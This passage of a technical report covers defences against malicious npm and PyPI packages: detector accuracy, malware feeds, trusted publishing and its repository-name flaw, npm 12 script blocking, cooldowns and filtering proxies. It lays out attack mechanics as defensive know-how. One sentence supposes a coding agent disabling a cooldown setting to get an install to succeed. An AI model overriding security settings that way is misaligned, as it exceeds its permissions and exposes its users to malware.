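| GuardDog | Static rules and taint analysis | 89.9% | 2.5% | 97.0% |
| ProfMal | Machine learning on a map of the package's behaviour | 77.4% | 1.7% | 97.6% |
| SAP (random forest) | Machine learning on code statistics | 66.3% | 0.07% | 99.9% |
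| GENIE | Static rules that follow data | 46.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| SocketAI | Language model alone | 44.4% | 0.7% | 98.2% |
| Packj (with sandbox) | Running the package | 95.5% | 64% | 56.8% |
| Packj (static) | List of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 86% | 50.4% |

Guo and colleagues attribute most of these differences to how each tool separates what code can do from what its author intends. The static version of Packj flags any package that uses certain sensitive functions, so it catches nearly all malware but also flags most harmless packages. GENIE, by contrast, misses malware that sends only one or two kinds of system information, because its rule for this type of theft requires at least three kinds to go to the same destination. GuardDog does better because it looks for a path from sensitive data to the network and ignores known legitimate install scripts.

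In 21% of the malicious versions, the attack was entirely in the install commands in `package.json`, so tools that examine only JavaScript files could not detect it.

Guo and colleagues found no evasion technique in 80% of the malware they studied, and suggest that simple attacks work because npm doesn't scan packages before publication. Malware was hardest to detect when it checked for a test environment or resisted analysis. For environment checks, the paper gives an average detection rate of 51.7% in one place and 39.5% in another. The static version of Packj caught all the malware that resisted analysis, but it also flags 86% of harmless packages, so this result is weak evidence of its accuracy.

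Some machine-learning tools also got worse at detecting newer malware. The decision-tree version of SAP caught 87% of the malware from 2021 but only 39% from 2023. The malware had become simpler rather than better hidden. Packages made an average of 6.8 calls to sensitive functions, down from 12.5, which made them look more like ordinary code. IntelGuard stayed above 91% in every period from 2021 onwards.

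GuardDog may score lower on malware from 2026. Two of its 22 rules produced over 90% of its detections, and one of those rules looks for install scripts, which 72% of the malware used. The data end in 2025, before npm 12 and the attacks on AsyncAPI and MemOS, which used no install script. The experts also used GuardDog and OSSGadget, another tested tool, to find the code they reviewed, so the labels may favour those two tools.

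### Results on PyPI

*CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) reports the best published scores for PyPI. Its system uses one language model to plan the investigation and two smaller assistants to carry it out. One assistant decodes disguised code, and the other looks up web addresses and fetches files from them. In a test on 500 malicious packages and 2,500 recent harmless ones, the system caught 98.4% of the malware on the first attempt and wrongly flagged two of the 2,475 harmless packages it finished, or 0.08%. Analysis of 33 packages timed out, but the system classified all 33 correctly within three attempts. The median analysis took four and a half minutes.

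CHASE might do less well on a new attack. All the malware in the test was already known, and the system can check addresses on VirusTotal, a service that collects security companies' verdicts. In Toda and Mori's worked example, seven companies had already flagged the address. Those verdicts would often be missing in the first minutes after a release.

CHASE also reads only `setup.py`, `__init__.py` and the files that `__init__.py` imports. It would not read the startup files in LiteLLM and `agent-framework`, or LiteLLM's infected proxy file. Toda and Mori cite an earlier finding that 87.6% of malicious packages run their code at installation or import. But when Montaruli and colleagues examined 92 malicious packages from spring 2025, 41% had the malicious code in some other source file, which CHASE would have read only if `__init__.py` imported it.

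Two groups have tested detectors on packages as they were published. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes PyGuard, which found 219 malicious packages on PyPI between March and June 2024. PyPI confirmed all of them, but the count doesn't show how many PyGuard missed. Montaruli and colleagues estimated how many their own detector missed by checking releases against public malware records as well as its alarms. It had caught 95% of the malware in an older collection, but only 71% in PyPI's new releases over 37 days in spring 2025. Adding recent releases to its training data raised this to 83%.

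GuardDog's detection rate depends heavily on the test. It caught 90% of the malware in the npm comparison. In Toda and Mori's test, it caught 85% but also flagged 8% of harmless packages. When Montaruli and colleagues limited false positives to 1% of harmless packages, it caught only 7% of the malware.

### Why most alarms can be false

In the npm comparison, almost half the packages were malicious. On a real registry very few are, and this changes what an alarm means. The share of alarms that are real, called the precision, is

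$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f},$$

where $p$ is the share of releases that are malicious, $r$ is the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless releases that it flags.

For illustration, suppose that 0.1% of releases are malicious ($p$), and that a detector catches 95% of those ($r$) and flags 1% of harmless releases ($f$). Out of 100,000 releases, it would catch 95 of the 100 malicious ones and flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The precision, or share of alarms that are real, would be about 9% (95 of 1,094). Catching every malicious release would barely raise the precision, because it would add only five real alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%.

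The live test on PyPI gave similar results. Of about 91,800 releases, 216 were malicious, or 0.24%. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, the detector caught 83% of the malicious releases and raised about 26 alarms a day, of which 19% were real. With the limit lowered to 0.1%, it caught only 43% and raised fewer than five alarms a day, of which 53% were real.

PyPI's maintainers have told researchers they can spend about 20 minutes a week on this work, so the first setting would overwhelm them. According to Montaruli and colleagues, PyPI began a malware-scanning pilot in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of false alarms.

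The next table applies the formula to the published scores, again assuming that 0.1% of releases are malicious.

| Detector | Precision in its test | Precision at 0.1% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| CHASE | 99.6% | 55% |
| SAP (random forest) | 99.9% | 49% |
| GENIE | 99.8% | 32% |
| IntelGuard | 98.2% | 6% |
| GuardDog (npm test) | 97.0% | 4% |

IntelGuard and GuardDog did best overall in the npm comparison, but here they score well below tools that miss far more malware. The real figures for the npm tools may be higher, since popular packages tend to cause more false alarms than ordinary ones. CHASE's figure is very uncertain because it comes from only two false alarms. Its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 0.01% and 0.3%, giving a precision of 25% to 91%.

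Requiring GuardDog and IntelGuard to agree removes fewer false alarms than it would if their mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, both would flag about three of the 7,288 harmless packages in the npm test, but the published scores imply that both flagged about 29. Some harmless packages evidently look suspicious by either method. If 0.1% of packages were malicious, about 18% of those flagged by both detectors would be malicious. Running GuardDog on every package, at about 2.6 seconds each, and having a language model review only what it flags would take less computation, but the model would never review anything GuardDog missed.

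Detecting malicious releases is easier for a company than for a registry because a company can limit its checks to the packages it uses. Montaruli and colleagues followed 584 dependencies of a large software company for 37 days, during which the packages had 1,596 releases. They ran a detector at a sensitive setting that had caught 91% of the malware on PyPI but also flagged 10% of harmless releases there. It raised 46 false alarms at the company, just over one a day, compared with about 250 a day on PyPI. None of the company's dependencies was attacked during this period, so the test couldn't measure how many attacks the detector would catch there.

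### Vulnerability scanners and malware feeds

Many organisations run a scanner that checks their dependencies against a list of known vulnerabilities, each identified by a CVE number. These lists mainly cover mistakes in legitimate software. When GitHub began publishing malware advisories in 2022, it said that malware is not eligible for the usual CVE process and that details about it are hard to track because registries typically take it down. A scanner that relies on CVE numbers can therefore miss a package that steals passwords.

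The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has run a public collection of reports on malicious packages since 2023. The reports use the same OSV format as many vulnerability databases, but their identifiers begin with MAL instead of CVE. *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026) shows how OSV-Scanner, a free program, can check a project's lockfile against these reports. In the paper's example, OSV-Scanner matched LiteLLM to MAL-2026-2144, the entry for the March attack.

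GitHub can also alert projects that depend on a listed package, if their owners turn the feature on. GitHub's *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026) announced these alerts in March. GitHub had paused an earlier version in 2022 because it caused too many false alarms when private packages shared a name with malicious public ones. In July, GitHub extended the alerts to PyPI when it began importing OpenSSF's reports, according to its *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026).

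GitHub publishes imported reports without having a person review each one, because a delay of days would help the attacker. A false report could therefore flag a popular, harmless package. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* describes three safeguards: an unusually large batch stops the import, staff can trace each advisory to the change in OpenSSF's collection that produced it, and they can reverse a whole batch at once. More than half of the new npm reports in OpenSSF's collection originally came from GitHub, so checking both feeds adds less than two independent feeds would.

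A feed can list a malicious release only after somebody has found it. Douglas writes that most malicious packages are listed within three days, but PyPI quarantined both bad `agent-framework` releases within 41 minutes of the first upload. In an attack that short, a feed mainly helps people find the bad release afterwards in a lockfile, cache or container image.

Some malware stays unlisted for much longer. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports on eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023. Advisories still didn't cover all of them in October 2026, according to *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (eSecurity Planet, 2026).

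## How npm and PyPI have changed publishing and installation

Malware feeds and outside scanners can help only after a malicious release is on the registry. The registries can act earlier, by making it harder to upload a release with stolen publishing access and by changing what runs during installation. GitHub has made both kinds of change to npm since September 2025, when it removed more than 500 packages infected by the first Shai-Hulud worm. PyPI had already adopted some of the same publishing rules.

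### Shorter-lived tokens and stricter logins

GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) proposed that maintainers publish by hand with two-factor authentication, use a token that lasts seven days, or use trusted publishing. Under the looser rule that took effect that October, new publishing tokens expire after seven days by default, but maintainers can choose up to 90, according to Speakeasy's *Securing Your NPM Publishing*.

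GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced that npm's older "classic" tokens, which had no expiry date, would be revoked in mid-November. It also announced a move from six-digit codes to passkeys and security keys for new two-factor setups. A fake login page can pass a stolen code to the real site, but it can't do this with a passkey, which works only on the site it was created for.

Expiry dates give little protection against malware that uses a token within minutes of stealing it, as a package worm does. Tokens that bypass two-factor authentication are especially useful to a worm because nobody has to approve the upload. After the attack on the `@antv` packages in May 2026, npm cancelled all bypass tokens with publishing rights, according to VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. But maintainers could create new ones. Mastra's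 attacker used a bypass token on June 17, so if the reset was complete, that token was less than a month old.

Since July 31, npm granular access tokens that bypass two-factor authentication can no longer create other tokens, add maintainers or change a package's trusted publishing settings. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) explains that a thief could previously have used one leaked token to take over an account. The tokens can still publish directly, but GitHub plans to end this in January 2027. After that, they will only be able to read private packages and submit releases for a maintainer's approval.

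npm has also slowed down attackers who take over an account. Since June 2026, a high-impact account becomes read-only for 72 hours after somebody changes its email address or uses a recovery code, GitHub reports. In September npm extended the recovery-code hold to all accounts. The account used against Mastra had a new email address, so the hold might have delayed that attack if it was already in force and npm counted the account as high-impact.

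PyPI has required two-factor authentication since January 2024, according to blog.stephane-robert.info. This protects the login, but a program can upload with a PyPI token and no second factor, so LiteLLM's attackers needed only the token.

### How a trusted-publishing exchange works

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in 2023, and npm followed in July 2025. Suppose the invented company Acme publishes `agent-kit` on npm from its GitHub repository `acme/agent-kit`:

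1. A maintainer logs in to npm and names the repository and the workflow file, `release.yml`, that may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, it asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub signs one that names the repository, the workflow and the branch, and is addressed to npm.
3. The workflow sends the token to npm. npm checks GitHub's signature and the expiry time, then compares the names with the maintainer's settings.
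4. If they match, npm returns a publishing credential that works only for a few minutes.
5. The workflow uses that credential to upload the release. If the source repository is public, npm also adds a provenance attestation automatically.

This protects Acme against some thefts but not others:

| What the attacker has | Can the attacker publish? |
|---|---|
| Files and stored secrets from a machine that holds no publishing token | Not with those alone, unless they include access to the repository |
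| A publishing credential from an old workflow run | No, it has expired |
| Code running inside the release workflow, as at TanStack | Yes, with a valid attestation |
| A GitHub account that can change the repository, as at Red Hat | Yes, with a valid attestation |
| An older npm token that the package still accepts, as at Mastra | Yes, without an attestation |

By default, npm still accepts packages published with tokens after a maintainer sets up trusted publishing, as the Mastra attack shows. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) told maintainers that npm would "only accept publishes from the specific workflow you've authorized", but this is true only if the maintainer also changes the package's publishing settings to disallow tokens.

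Maintainers can narrow the rule further by naming a GitHub environment, a group of settings that can limit which branches may run a job. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the attacker in the Red Hat case ran a fake release workflow from short-lived branches. An environment restricted to the main branch would probably have blocked that workflow, unless the attacker could use the stolen account to change the restriction.

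Valid attestations have continued to appear on malicious releases. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another case from September. In the blog Adventures in Nodeland, a Node.js maintainer whom attackers had also approached similarly argues that provenance would have made the compromised maintainer in the Axios attack appear trustworthy.

### Keeping attackers out of the release workflow

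Because trusted publishing relies on the workflow, GitHub also changed GitHub Actions in June 2026 to stop less trusted workflows from changing the cache they share with other workflows. This blocks the method that TanStack's attacker used.

That month GitHub also changed its standard checkout step, which copies a repository's code into a build job. By default, the step no longer fetches an outsider's code in workflows started by `pull_request_target` and similar triggers. Attackers still got into AsyncAPI in July through a `pull_request_target` workflow. GitHub later said it would block that trigger by default in all public repositories on December 2.

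npm itself rejects trusted-publishing tokens from workflows started by `pull_request_target` or, since October, by a comment on an issue. This wouldn't have stopped the TanStack attack, because there the malware took its token from the real release workflow. The cache restriction would have been much more useful.

### Approval before release

In May 2026 npm introduced staged publishing. A workflow submits a release with `npm stage publish`, but the release doesn't become public until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication, so malware running in the workflow can't approve a release it submits.

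Staged publishing is optional. Since September 3, every trusted-publishing configuration can stage releases, while direct publishing needs a separate permission. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends leaving that permission off. A package can now have several configurations, and npm accepts an upload that matches any one of them. A strict configuration for stable releases therefore doesn't prevent direct publishing if a looser one for test versions allows it.

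Projects that still need a token can use one that only stages releases. npm rejects direct uploads made with such a token, even if it is set to bypass two-factor authentication. But GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that the token can still be used to deprecate versions and move tags. Someone who stole the token could point `latest` at an old version with a known vulnerability, without uploading any code.

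Until the end of September, npm's trusted publishing could not move dist-tags, so some projects kept a long-lived token only for that. GitHub then added a separate permission for moving them, which is off by default (*Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing*, 2026).

Approval depends on how carefully the maintainer checks each release. TanStack's maintainers had just merged two fixes, and the malicious releases had ordinary-looking version numbers, so a busy maintainer might have approved them as the expected releases. The queue would still have given somebody time to notice that the tests had failed.

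npm also scans each release for malware before making it available, and maintainers can't approve a staged release until the scan ends. The scanning began in July 2026, but in September npm still published three malicious versions of the MemOS plugin. A maintainer shouldn't take a completed scan as proof that a release is safe.

PyPI projects can get a similar pause by running their release job in a GitHub environment that requires a reviewer. But only GitHub enforces that pause, so someone with a PyPI token can still upload directly.

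### The repository-name flaw of October 2026

In October 2026 Bloom Security disclosed SlugFest, a flaw in how npm matched repositories. It exposed more than 1,500 packages, which together had over a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average.

Every GitHub repository has a name, such as `acme/agent-kit`, and a permanent numeric ID. GitHub includes both in its identity tokens, but npm checked only the name. The name can change hands:

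1. Acme sets up trusted publishing for `agent-kit` from `acme/agent-kit`.
2. Acme then renames its GitHub account, which frees the name `acme`.
3. An attacker registers `acme`, creates a repository called `agent-kit` and adds a workflow file named `release.yml`.
4. The attacker runs the workflow. GitHub issues a genuine token with the expected names, and npm accepts the upload.

Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package. Zorz (2026) notes in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that a release published this way also gets a valid attestation, which names the attacker's repository.

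The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the attack worked only if the repository had never published a version of the package. A popular package could still meet this condition if its maintainers had set up trusted publishing but kept releasing with a token. GitHub also permanently retires the names of some repositories, including those cloned more than 100 times in the week before the owner's account was renamed or deleted. Bloom counted only packages whose repository names were available.

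Under GitHub's fix, announced on October 2, a new configuration expires unless it is used to publish a release within 48 hours. When the first release is published, npm ties the configuration to the repository's permanent ID. Ordinary edits don't extend the deadline, and moving to another repository requires a new configuration. Until the first release, npm still identifies the repository by name alone, so an attacker would have to take over the name within those two days.

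Zorz points out that GitHub didn't say in its statement whether npm also tied permanent IDs to older configurations that had already been used to publish. If The Hacker News's account is right, those configurations were not exposed to this attack.

Nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw. According to Adebayo, Bloom says it stopped a customer's AI agent from installing one of the exposed packages, but an exposed package isn't necessarily malicious.

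The fix took almost four months. Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub last replied on July 8 and left six later messages unanswered. GitHub already knew about the underlying problem. In April, GitHub (2026) warned that a new owner of a recycled name could gain access to cloud accounts that trusted the previous owner, and started adding permanent IDs to the field that cloud services check. PyPI was less exposed because its trusted publishing also checks the repository owner's permanent ID.

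### What npm 12 blocks, and what breaks

npm 12, released on July 8, 2026, blocks several ways of running code or fetching packages that earlier versions allowed by default. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) gives the details:

| During installation | Default in npm 12 |
|---|---|
| A dependency's `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall` scripts | Blocked until the project approves them |
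| Automatic compilation triggered by `binding.gyp` | Blocked until the project approves it |
| `prepare` scripts of dependencies from Git or local folders | Blocked until the project approves them |
| Dependencies fetched from Git | Refused unless the user allows them |
| Dependencies fetched from other web addresses | Refused unless the user allows them |
| Dependencies from local files and folders | Still allowed |
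| The project's own scripts | Still run |

The rule on Git dependencies would have stopped the TanStack packages from starting their malware, since they fetched their loader from GitHub.

A developer can run `npm approve-scripts --allow-scripts-pending` to list the scripts that still need a decision, then approve or deny each package. npm records the decisions in `package.json`, so colleagues and build servers get them along with the project's code. npm 11.16 and later versions of npm 11 warn about what npm 12 will block, so a team can make these decisions before upgrading.

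The change mainly breaks packages that compile native code or download a program during installation. The install can finish normally, but the application then fails when it tries to load the missing part. Projects that depend on a Git repository can fail earlier, during installation, because npm won't fetch the repository. InfoQ (2026) expects problems for teams that have never checked what runs when they install their dependencies.

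These teams may approve everything on the list to get a build working again, which would restore much of the old risk. Even a careful approval can become dangerous if it covers a package's future versions, because an attacker who takes over the package can put malware in the approved script.

npm was not the first package manager to do this. pnpm, an alternative that also installs from the npm registry, had blocked dependency scripts since January 2025. npm's new defaults also don't protect people who keep an older version, and many will, because Node.js comes with its own copy of npm.

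### Startup files in Python

Python has no approval list, like the one in npm 12, for code that runs when the interpreter starts. PEP 829, the accepted proposal described earlier, replaces the format of startup files but doesn't require users to approve the code in them. Blocking startup code altogether would be harder because some legitimate tools, such as those that measure test coverage, rely on it.

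The old format will also remain usable for years. Python 3.18 will drop it in 2029, if Python keeps to one release each October. Python 3.17 will still run the old `import` lines and will receive security fixes until 2033 if it gets the usual five years of support.

### Removing a bad release

PyPI's administrators can quarantine a suspect project. A quarantined project disappears from the index that pip reads, so nobody can install it, and its owners can't upload or delete anything. PyPI keeps the files for investigation, after which an administrator restores or deletes the project. Because quarantine is reversible, PyPI can act on a credible report before it has finished analysing the code.

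Project owners can also "yank" a release themselves. pip then ignores the release when choosing from a version range but still installs it for anyone who requests that exact version, so yanking suits a release with a bug but not one containing malware.

On npm, maintainers can unpublish a version within 72 hours of uploading it if no other public package depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. The strict rules date from 2016, when a developer removed `left-pad`, an 11-line package, and broke builds at many companies. They now hinder maintainers trying to remove malware, as TanStack found. npm's staff can remove a version even if other packages depend on it. If the whole package is malicious, they often leave an empty placeholder so nobody else can claim the name.

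After a version is removed, npm doesn't let anyone reuse its version number, and PyPI doesn't let anyone reuse the names of its uploaded files. Without these rules, if an attacker published `agent-kit` 2.3.1, Acme could replace it with a clean 2.3.1. Some computers and company mirrors would still hold the malicious copy under the same number, and an investigator who saw "2.3.1" in a log couldn't tell which one had run. Installs using lockfiles made from the malicious copy would also fail, because the clean copy's checksum would differ.

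The ban also protects good releases. Without it, an attacker with publishing rights could delete an old, trusted version and upload malware in its place, reaching people who had pinned that version without a checksum.

PyPI has a related problem because one release can contain several files. An attacker could add a malicious wheel to an old release that had only a source distribution, and pip would normally install the wheel instead. According to blog.stephane-robert.info, PyPI now freezes releases after 14 days, so attackers can no longer add files to older versions.

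### The burden on maintainers

Many maintainers are volunteers, and the new publishing rules give them more work. Maintainers who keep using npm tokens have to replace them at least every 90 days. Switching to trusted publishing requires changing the build workflow, and one maintainer found that npm's instructions left out some necessary steps (philna.sh, 2026). npm's command-line tool can set up trusted publishing only for a package that already exists, so a new project has to make its first release another way.

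Trusted publishing also works only with certain build services. npm first supported machines hosted by GitHub and GitLab, then added CircleCI in April 2026. People who publish from their own servers still need tokens or a manual login. In the discussion *NPM to implement staged publishing after turbulent shift off classic tokens*, one commenter called the removal of ordinary credentials "extremely aggressive", and another complained that only large companies could become trusted publishers.

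PyPI's documentation, quoted in the same discussion, explains that PyPI has limited resources and plans to support only services that a reasonable number of its users publish from. It also expects those services to be reliable and secure. This second condition is reasonable because anyone who broke into a supported service could impersonate every project that publishes through it. But the policy also makes open-source projects more dependent on a few companies.

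GitHub has acknowledged that replacing tokens often is hard for automated projects. It spread the first changes over several weeks, then put off further cuts to token lifetimes until maintainers had better tools for switching. Since February 2026, according to GitHub, maintainers have been able to set up trusted publishing for many packages with one command. The stage-only tokens and the separate permissions for tags deal with other complaints.

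These tools make switching easier but don't require it. InfoQ observes that npm applies only the moderate changes automatically, and that adoption of trusted and staged publishing remains uneven. It also reports that developers have long asked for author-side signing, in which maintainers sign releases with their own keys, and that npm has declined to add it for a decade because it would deter contributors.

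Author-side signing might have stopped the TanStack attack if the maintainers had kept their keys off the build server and users' package managers had required the signatures. It would have protected Mastra less reliably, because the attacker controlled a maintainer's computer and might have been able to use a key stored there.

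## What package users can do before and after a bad install

Package users can choose which releases to accept, what code runs during installation and which secrets that code can reach, although they can't make maintainers publish more safely. The table shows the current settings in the four package managers that agent developers are most likely to use. Each setting has a drawback, usually slower updates or builds that stop until somebody makes a decision.

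| Precaution | npm | pnpm | pip | uv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install only what the lockfile lists | `npm ci` | `pnpm install --frozen-lockfile` | `--require-hashes` | `uv sync --locked` |
| Refuse releases under a week old | `min-release-age=7` | `minimumReleaseAge: 10080` | `--uploaded-prior-to P7D` | `exclude-newer = "7 days"` |
| Run no package code during installation | `ignore-scripts=true` | Default, except for packages in `allowBuilds` | `--only-binary :all:` | `no-build = true` |
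| Download through a company registry | `registry` | `registries` | `--index-url` | `[[tool.uv.index]]` |

### Exact versions and enforced lockfiles

A developer can pin a direct dependency with `npm install --save-exact`, but only a lockfile also pins transitive dependencies. The developer also needs an install command that won't change the lockfile. If the manifest and lockfile don't match, `npm install` updates the lockfile, while `npm ci` stops with an error. Snyk calls lockfiles the deciding factor in who was exposed to the Mastra attack.

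Pip's `--require-hashes` option rejects any file whose checksum is missing from the requirements file. Since version 26.1, pip can also install from a standard lockfile called `pylock.toml`, though PyPA's *Announcement* describes this as experimental. Willison (2026) ran `pip lock` on two command-line tools and got a 519-line file, which gives an idea of how much a person would have to review.

Enforcing a lockfile doesn't help if the malicious version is already in it. pnpm reduces this risk by checking every lockfile entry against its security rules before installing. This stops a contributor from bringing in a day-old release by committing a lockfile made under looser rules, unless the project has set `trustLockfile` to skip the check.

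With a lockfile, fixes no longer arrive automatically. Someone has to update the lockfile, or a bot such as Dependabot or Renovate has to propose the updates. A bot that always proposes the newest release can bring in malware as quickly as an unlocked install would.

### Cooldowns

A cooldown makes the package manager ignore any release younger than a set age. According to Willison, pnpm added one in September 2025, uv in December, and pip and npm in early 2026. Of the four tools in the table, only pnpm has its cooldown on by default, set to one day (1,440 minutes).

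The Mastra attack shows how a 12-hour cooldown works. According to Penligent's summary of Mastra's report, the first malicious upload came at 01:12 UTC on June 17, and Mastra had removed or deprecated the last malicious version by 06:57, less than six hours later.

| Release | Uploaded (UTC) | Age at 01:12 on June 17 | Allowed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| `easy-day-js` 1.11.21 (clean) | June 16, 07:05 | 18 hours | June 16, 19:05 |
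| `easy-day-js` 1.11.22 (malicious) | June 17, 01:01 | 11 minutes | June 17, 13:01 |
| First altered Mastra package | June 17, 01:12 | 0 minutes | June 17, 13:12 |

The cooldown would have blocked 1.11.22 until six hours after the clean-up ended. It would have allowed 1.11.21, but most projects would never have needed that version, because the cooldown would also have blocked the altered Mastra packages. Those projects would have stayed on the previous version of Mastra, which didn't use `easy-day-js`.

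The clean version would have protected a developer who had exempted Mastra's packages from the cooldown. In npm, an exemption covers the named package but not its dependencies. npm would have installed the altered Mastra package, but with `easy-day-js` 1.11.21, the newest version old enough to pass the cooldown, so no malware would have run.

Mastra could deprecate but not remove six of its altered versions, so those might have passed the cooldown that afternoon. They were dangerous only while npm offered `easy-day-js` 1.11.22, which Snyk says npm removed the same day.

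A longer cooldown can rule out every version of a package. At 01:12, for example, both versions of `easy-day-js` were less than a day old. When no version is old enough, pnpm's built-in one-day rule lets it install one that is too new, according to pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings*. If a developer sets `minimumReleaseAge` explicitly, the installation fails instead. Writing `minimumReleaseAge: 1440` in the settings file is therefore safer than relying on the default, even though both set a one-day cooldown.

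The right length depends on how long malicious releases usually stay available:

| Malicious release | Time on the registry | Does a one-day cooldown block it? | Does a seven-day cooldown block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `agent-framework` 1.26.1 | 31 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | About two and a half hours | Yes | Yes |
| `mistralai` 2.4.6 | About three hours | Yes | Yes |
| Mastra's packages | Up to five and three-quarter hours | Yes | Yes |
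| MemOS plugin on npm | Between three hours and six days | Uncertain | Yes |

pnpm's settings page says registries remove most malicious releases within an hour. Only the `agent-framework` release in this table came down that fast, so a cooldown of an hour or two would have been too short for most of these attacks. One day covers nearly all of them, and a week leaves room for a slow removal like that of the MemOS plugin.

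The settings differ in ways that can leave gaps:

- pip counts only whole days, as Willison notes, so it can't apply a relative 12-hour cooldown. pnpm and uv can.
- uv checks the upload time of each file separately, so it treats a wheel that somebody adds to an old release as new. It doesn't apply the cooldown to dependencies from Git.
- Before version 12, pnpm silently ignored settings it didn't recognise. Kochan, in *pnpm 12.0*, notes that a developer who misspelled `minimumReleaseAge` had no protection and no warning.
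- A project's lockfile doesn't cover tools that developers install separately, and its cooldown may not either. LiteLLM reached FutureSearch's engineer through an editor plugin. For Python command-line tools, pipx's *Dependency cooldown* describes a setting, `PIPX_COOLDOWN`, that covers every tool installed with pipx on a machine.

Cooldowns can also break automated updates. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes a case in which Dependabot proposed an update to one package and also wrote an hours-old release of another, `caniuse-lite`, into the lockfile. The build failed because that release was too new for pnpm's age limit. Renovate avoids this in npm projects by passing npm a cutoff date when it creates the lockfile, so the age limit also applies to transitive dependencies.

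### Do cooldowns delay security fixes?

Cooldowns also delay security fixes. With a seven-day cooldown, a project can't automatically install a fix released on Monday until the following Monday. If the fix is too new, `npm audit fix` keeps the vulnerable version, warns the developer and exits with an error code, according to npm's *Config*. InfoQ (2026) recommends pairing pip's cooldown with a tool that reports known vulnerabilities, such as Dependabot or pip-audit, so that the team learns about an urgent fix and can install it early.

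All four package managers allow exceptions to the minimum release age. npm's `min-release-age-exclude` exempts a package by name, so that package's new releases skip the wait until somebody removes the entry. pnpm can exempt a single version, which is safer. In a blog article on protecting a newsroom's software, pnpm (2025) describes how the team had to stop assuming that the newest version is best, and shows a single-version exception for a critical fix.

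A developer should check that a fix is genuine before making an exception for it. Anyone who had rushed to exempt `agent-framework` 1.26.2, which looked like a repair of 1.26.1, would have installed the malware.

Delaying most fixes by a day probably matters little, because few teams update within hours anyway. But if attackers are already exploiting a flaw in software exposed to the internet, the delay can be more dangerous than the small chance that the fix is malicious.

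### Would anyone find malware if everyone waited?

Even if all users waited before installing new releases, the people who look for malware would still find most of it, because they don't wait. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* names Socket, Snyk, Xygeni and Aikido as companies that find compromised packages early. In the Mastra attack, neither Socket's scanner nor Microsoft's check of npm's public records depended on a user being infected first.

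The LiteLLM attack is the best evidence for the objection. An engineer found the malware because it crashed his computer, and a cooldown would have kept it off that computer. Scanners might have caught it later that day, though. It is also unlikely that everyone would wait, because PyPI found with LiteLLM that many people install the newest release automatically.

People who wait benefit from the work of those who report, examine and remove malware, as *pip v26.1 adds support for “Relative Dependency Cooldowns”* acknowledges. If everyone used cooldowns, registries and security companies would have to find more of the malware themselves, and attackers would have more reason to write malware that stays inactive for a week or two.

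InfoQ cites the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used across Linux, as an attack that cooldowns don't protect against. An engineer found it in 2024 while investigating slow logins, after it had gone undetected for almost five weeks. Few teams could delay every update that long.

pnpm has another check that works even if nobody has found the malware. With `trustPolicy: no-downgrade`, pnpm refuses a release if an earlier one had stronger evidence of where it came from. This would have blocked the altered Mastra packages but not TanStack's malicious releases, which carried valid attestations. The setting is off by default, and it also blocks a genuine release if the maintainer publishes it by hand after a failed build.

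### Install scripts

npm has blocked dependency scripts by default since version 12, and pnpm since version 10, so the main risk is now in the scripts a team approves. By default, `npm approve-scripts` records the exact version, so the next release needs a new approval. A team can switch to approving every version of a package, which is less work but gives up this protection.

Setting `ignore-scripts=true` is stricter, because it overrides all approvals. It suits a job that only checks or tests code, but packages that compile native components will be incomplete. It also skips some of the project's own scripts, such as a `pretest` script that prepares files for `npm test`.

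The Python equivalent is to accept only wheels. Packages with no wheel for the user's system then won't install, a common problem on unusual hardware. Neither approach blocks startup files or malware that runs when a program imports or uses the package, as in the MemOS attack.

### A filtering proxy

A company can route every download through its own registry, a server that fetches packages from npm or PyPI and passes on only those that meet the company's rules. This lets one team apply a cooldown and a list of blocked packages to every developer, build server and coding agent.

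Settings on individual computers are easier to get around. In npm, a project's `.npmrc` file takes priority over the user's, and a command-line option takes priority over both. A carelessly written `.npmrc` in a repository, or a coding agent trying to make an install succeed, could therefore turn the cooldown off. A proxy prevents this only if the company's firewall also blocks direct access to the public registries.

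The proxy must also supply accurate upload times, because package managers handle missing ones differently. uv treats a file with no upload time as unavailable, so the installation fails. By default, pnpm skips the cooldown for a package with no upload time and installs it, but setting `minimumReleaseAgeIgnoreMissingTime: false` makes pnpm fail too.

AWS provides a sample script for its hosted registry, CodeArtifact. The script looks up the age of every package in an npm lockfile and stops the build if any is too new. AWS warns in its documentation that the registry's default Python index contains no upload times, and that older records may lack them even in the newer format. It recommends treating a version without an upload time as unverifiable.

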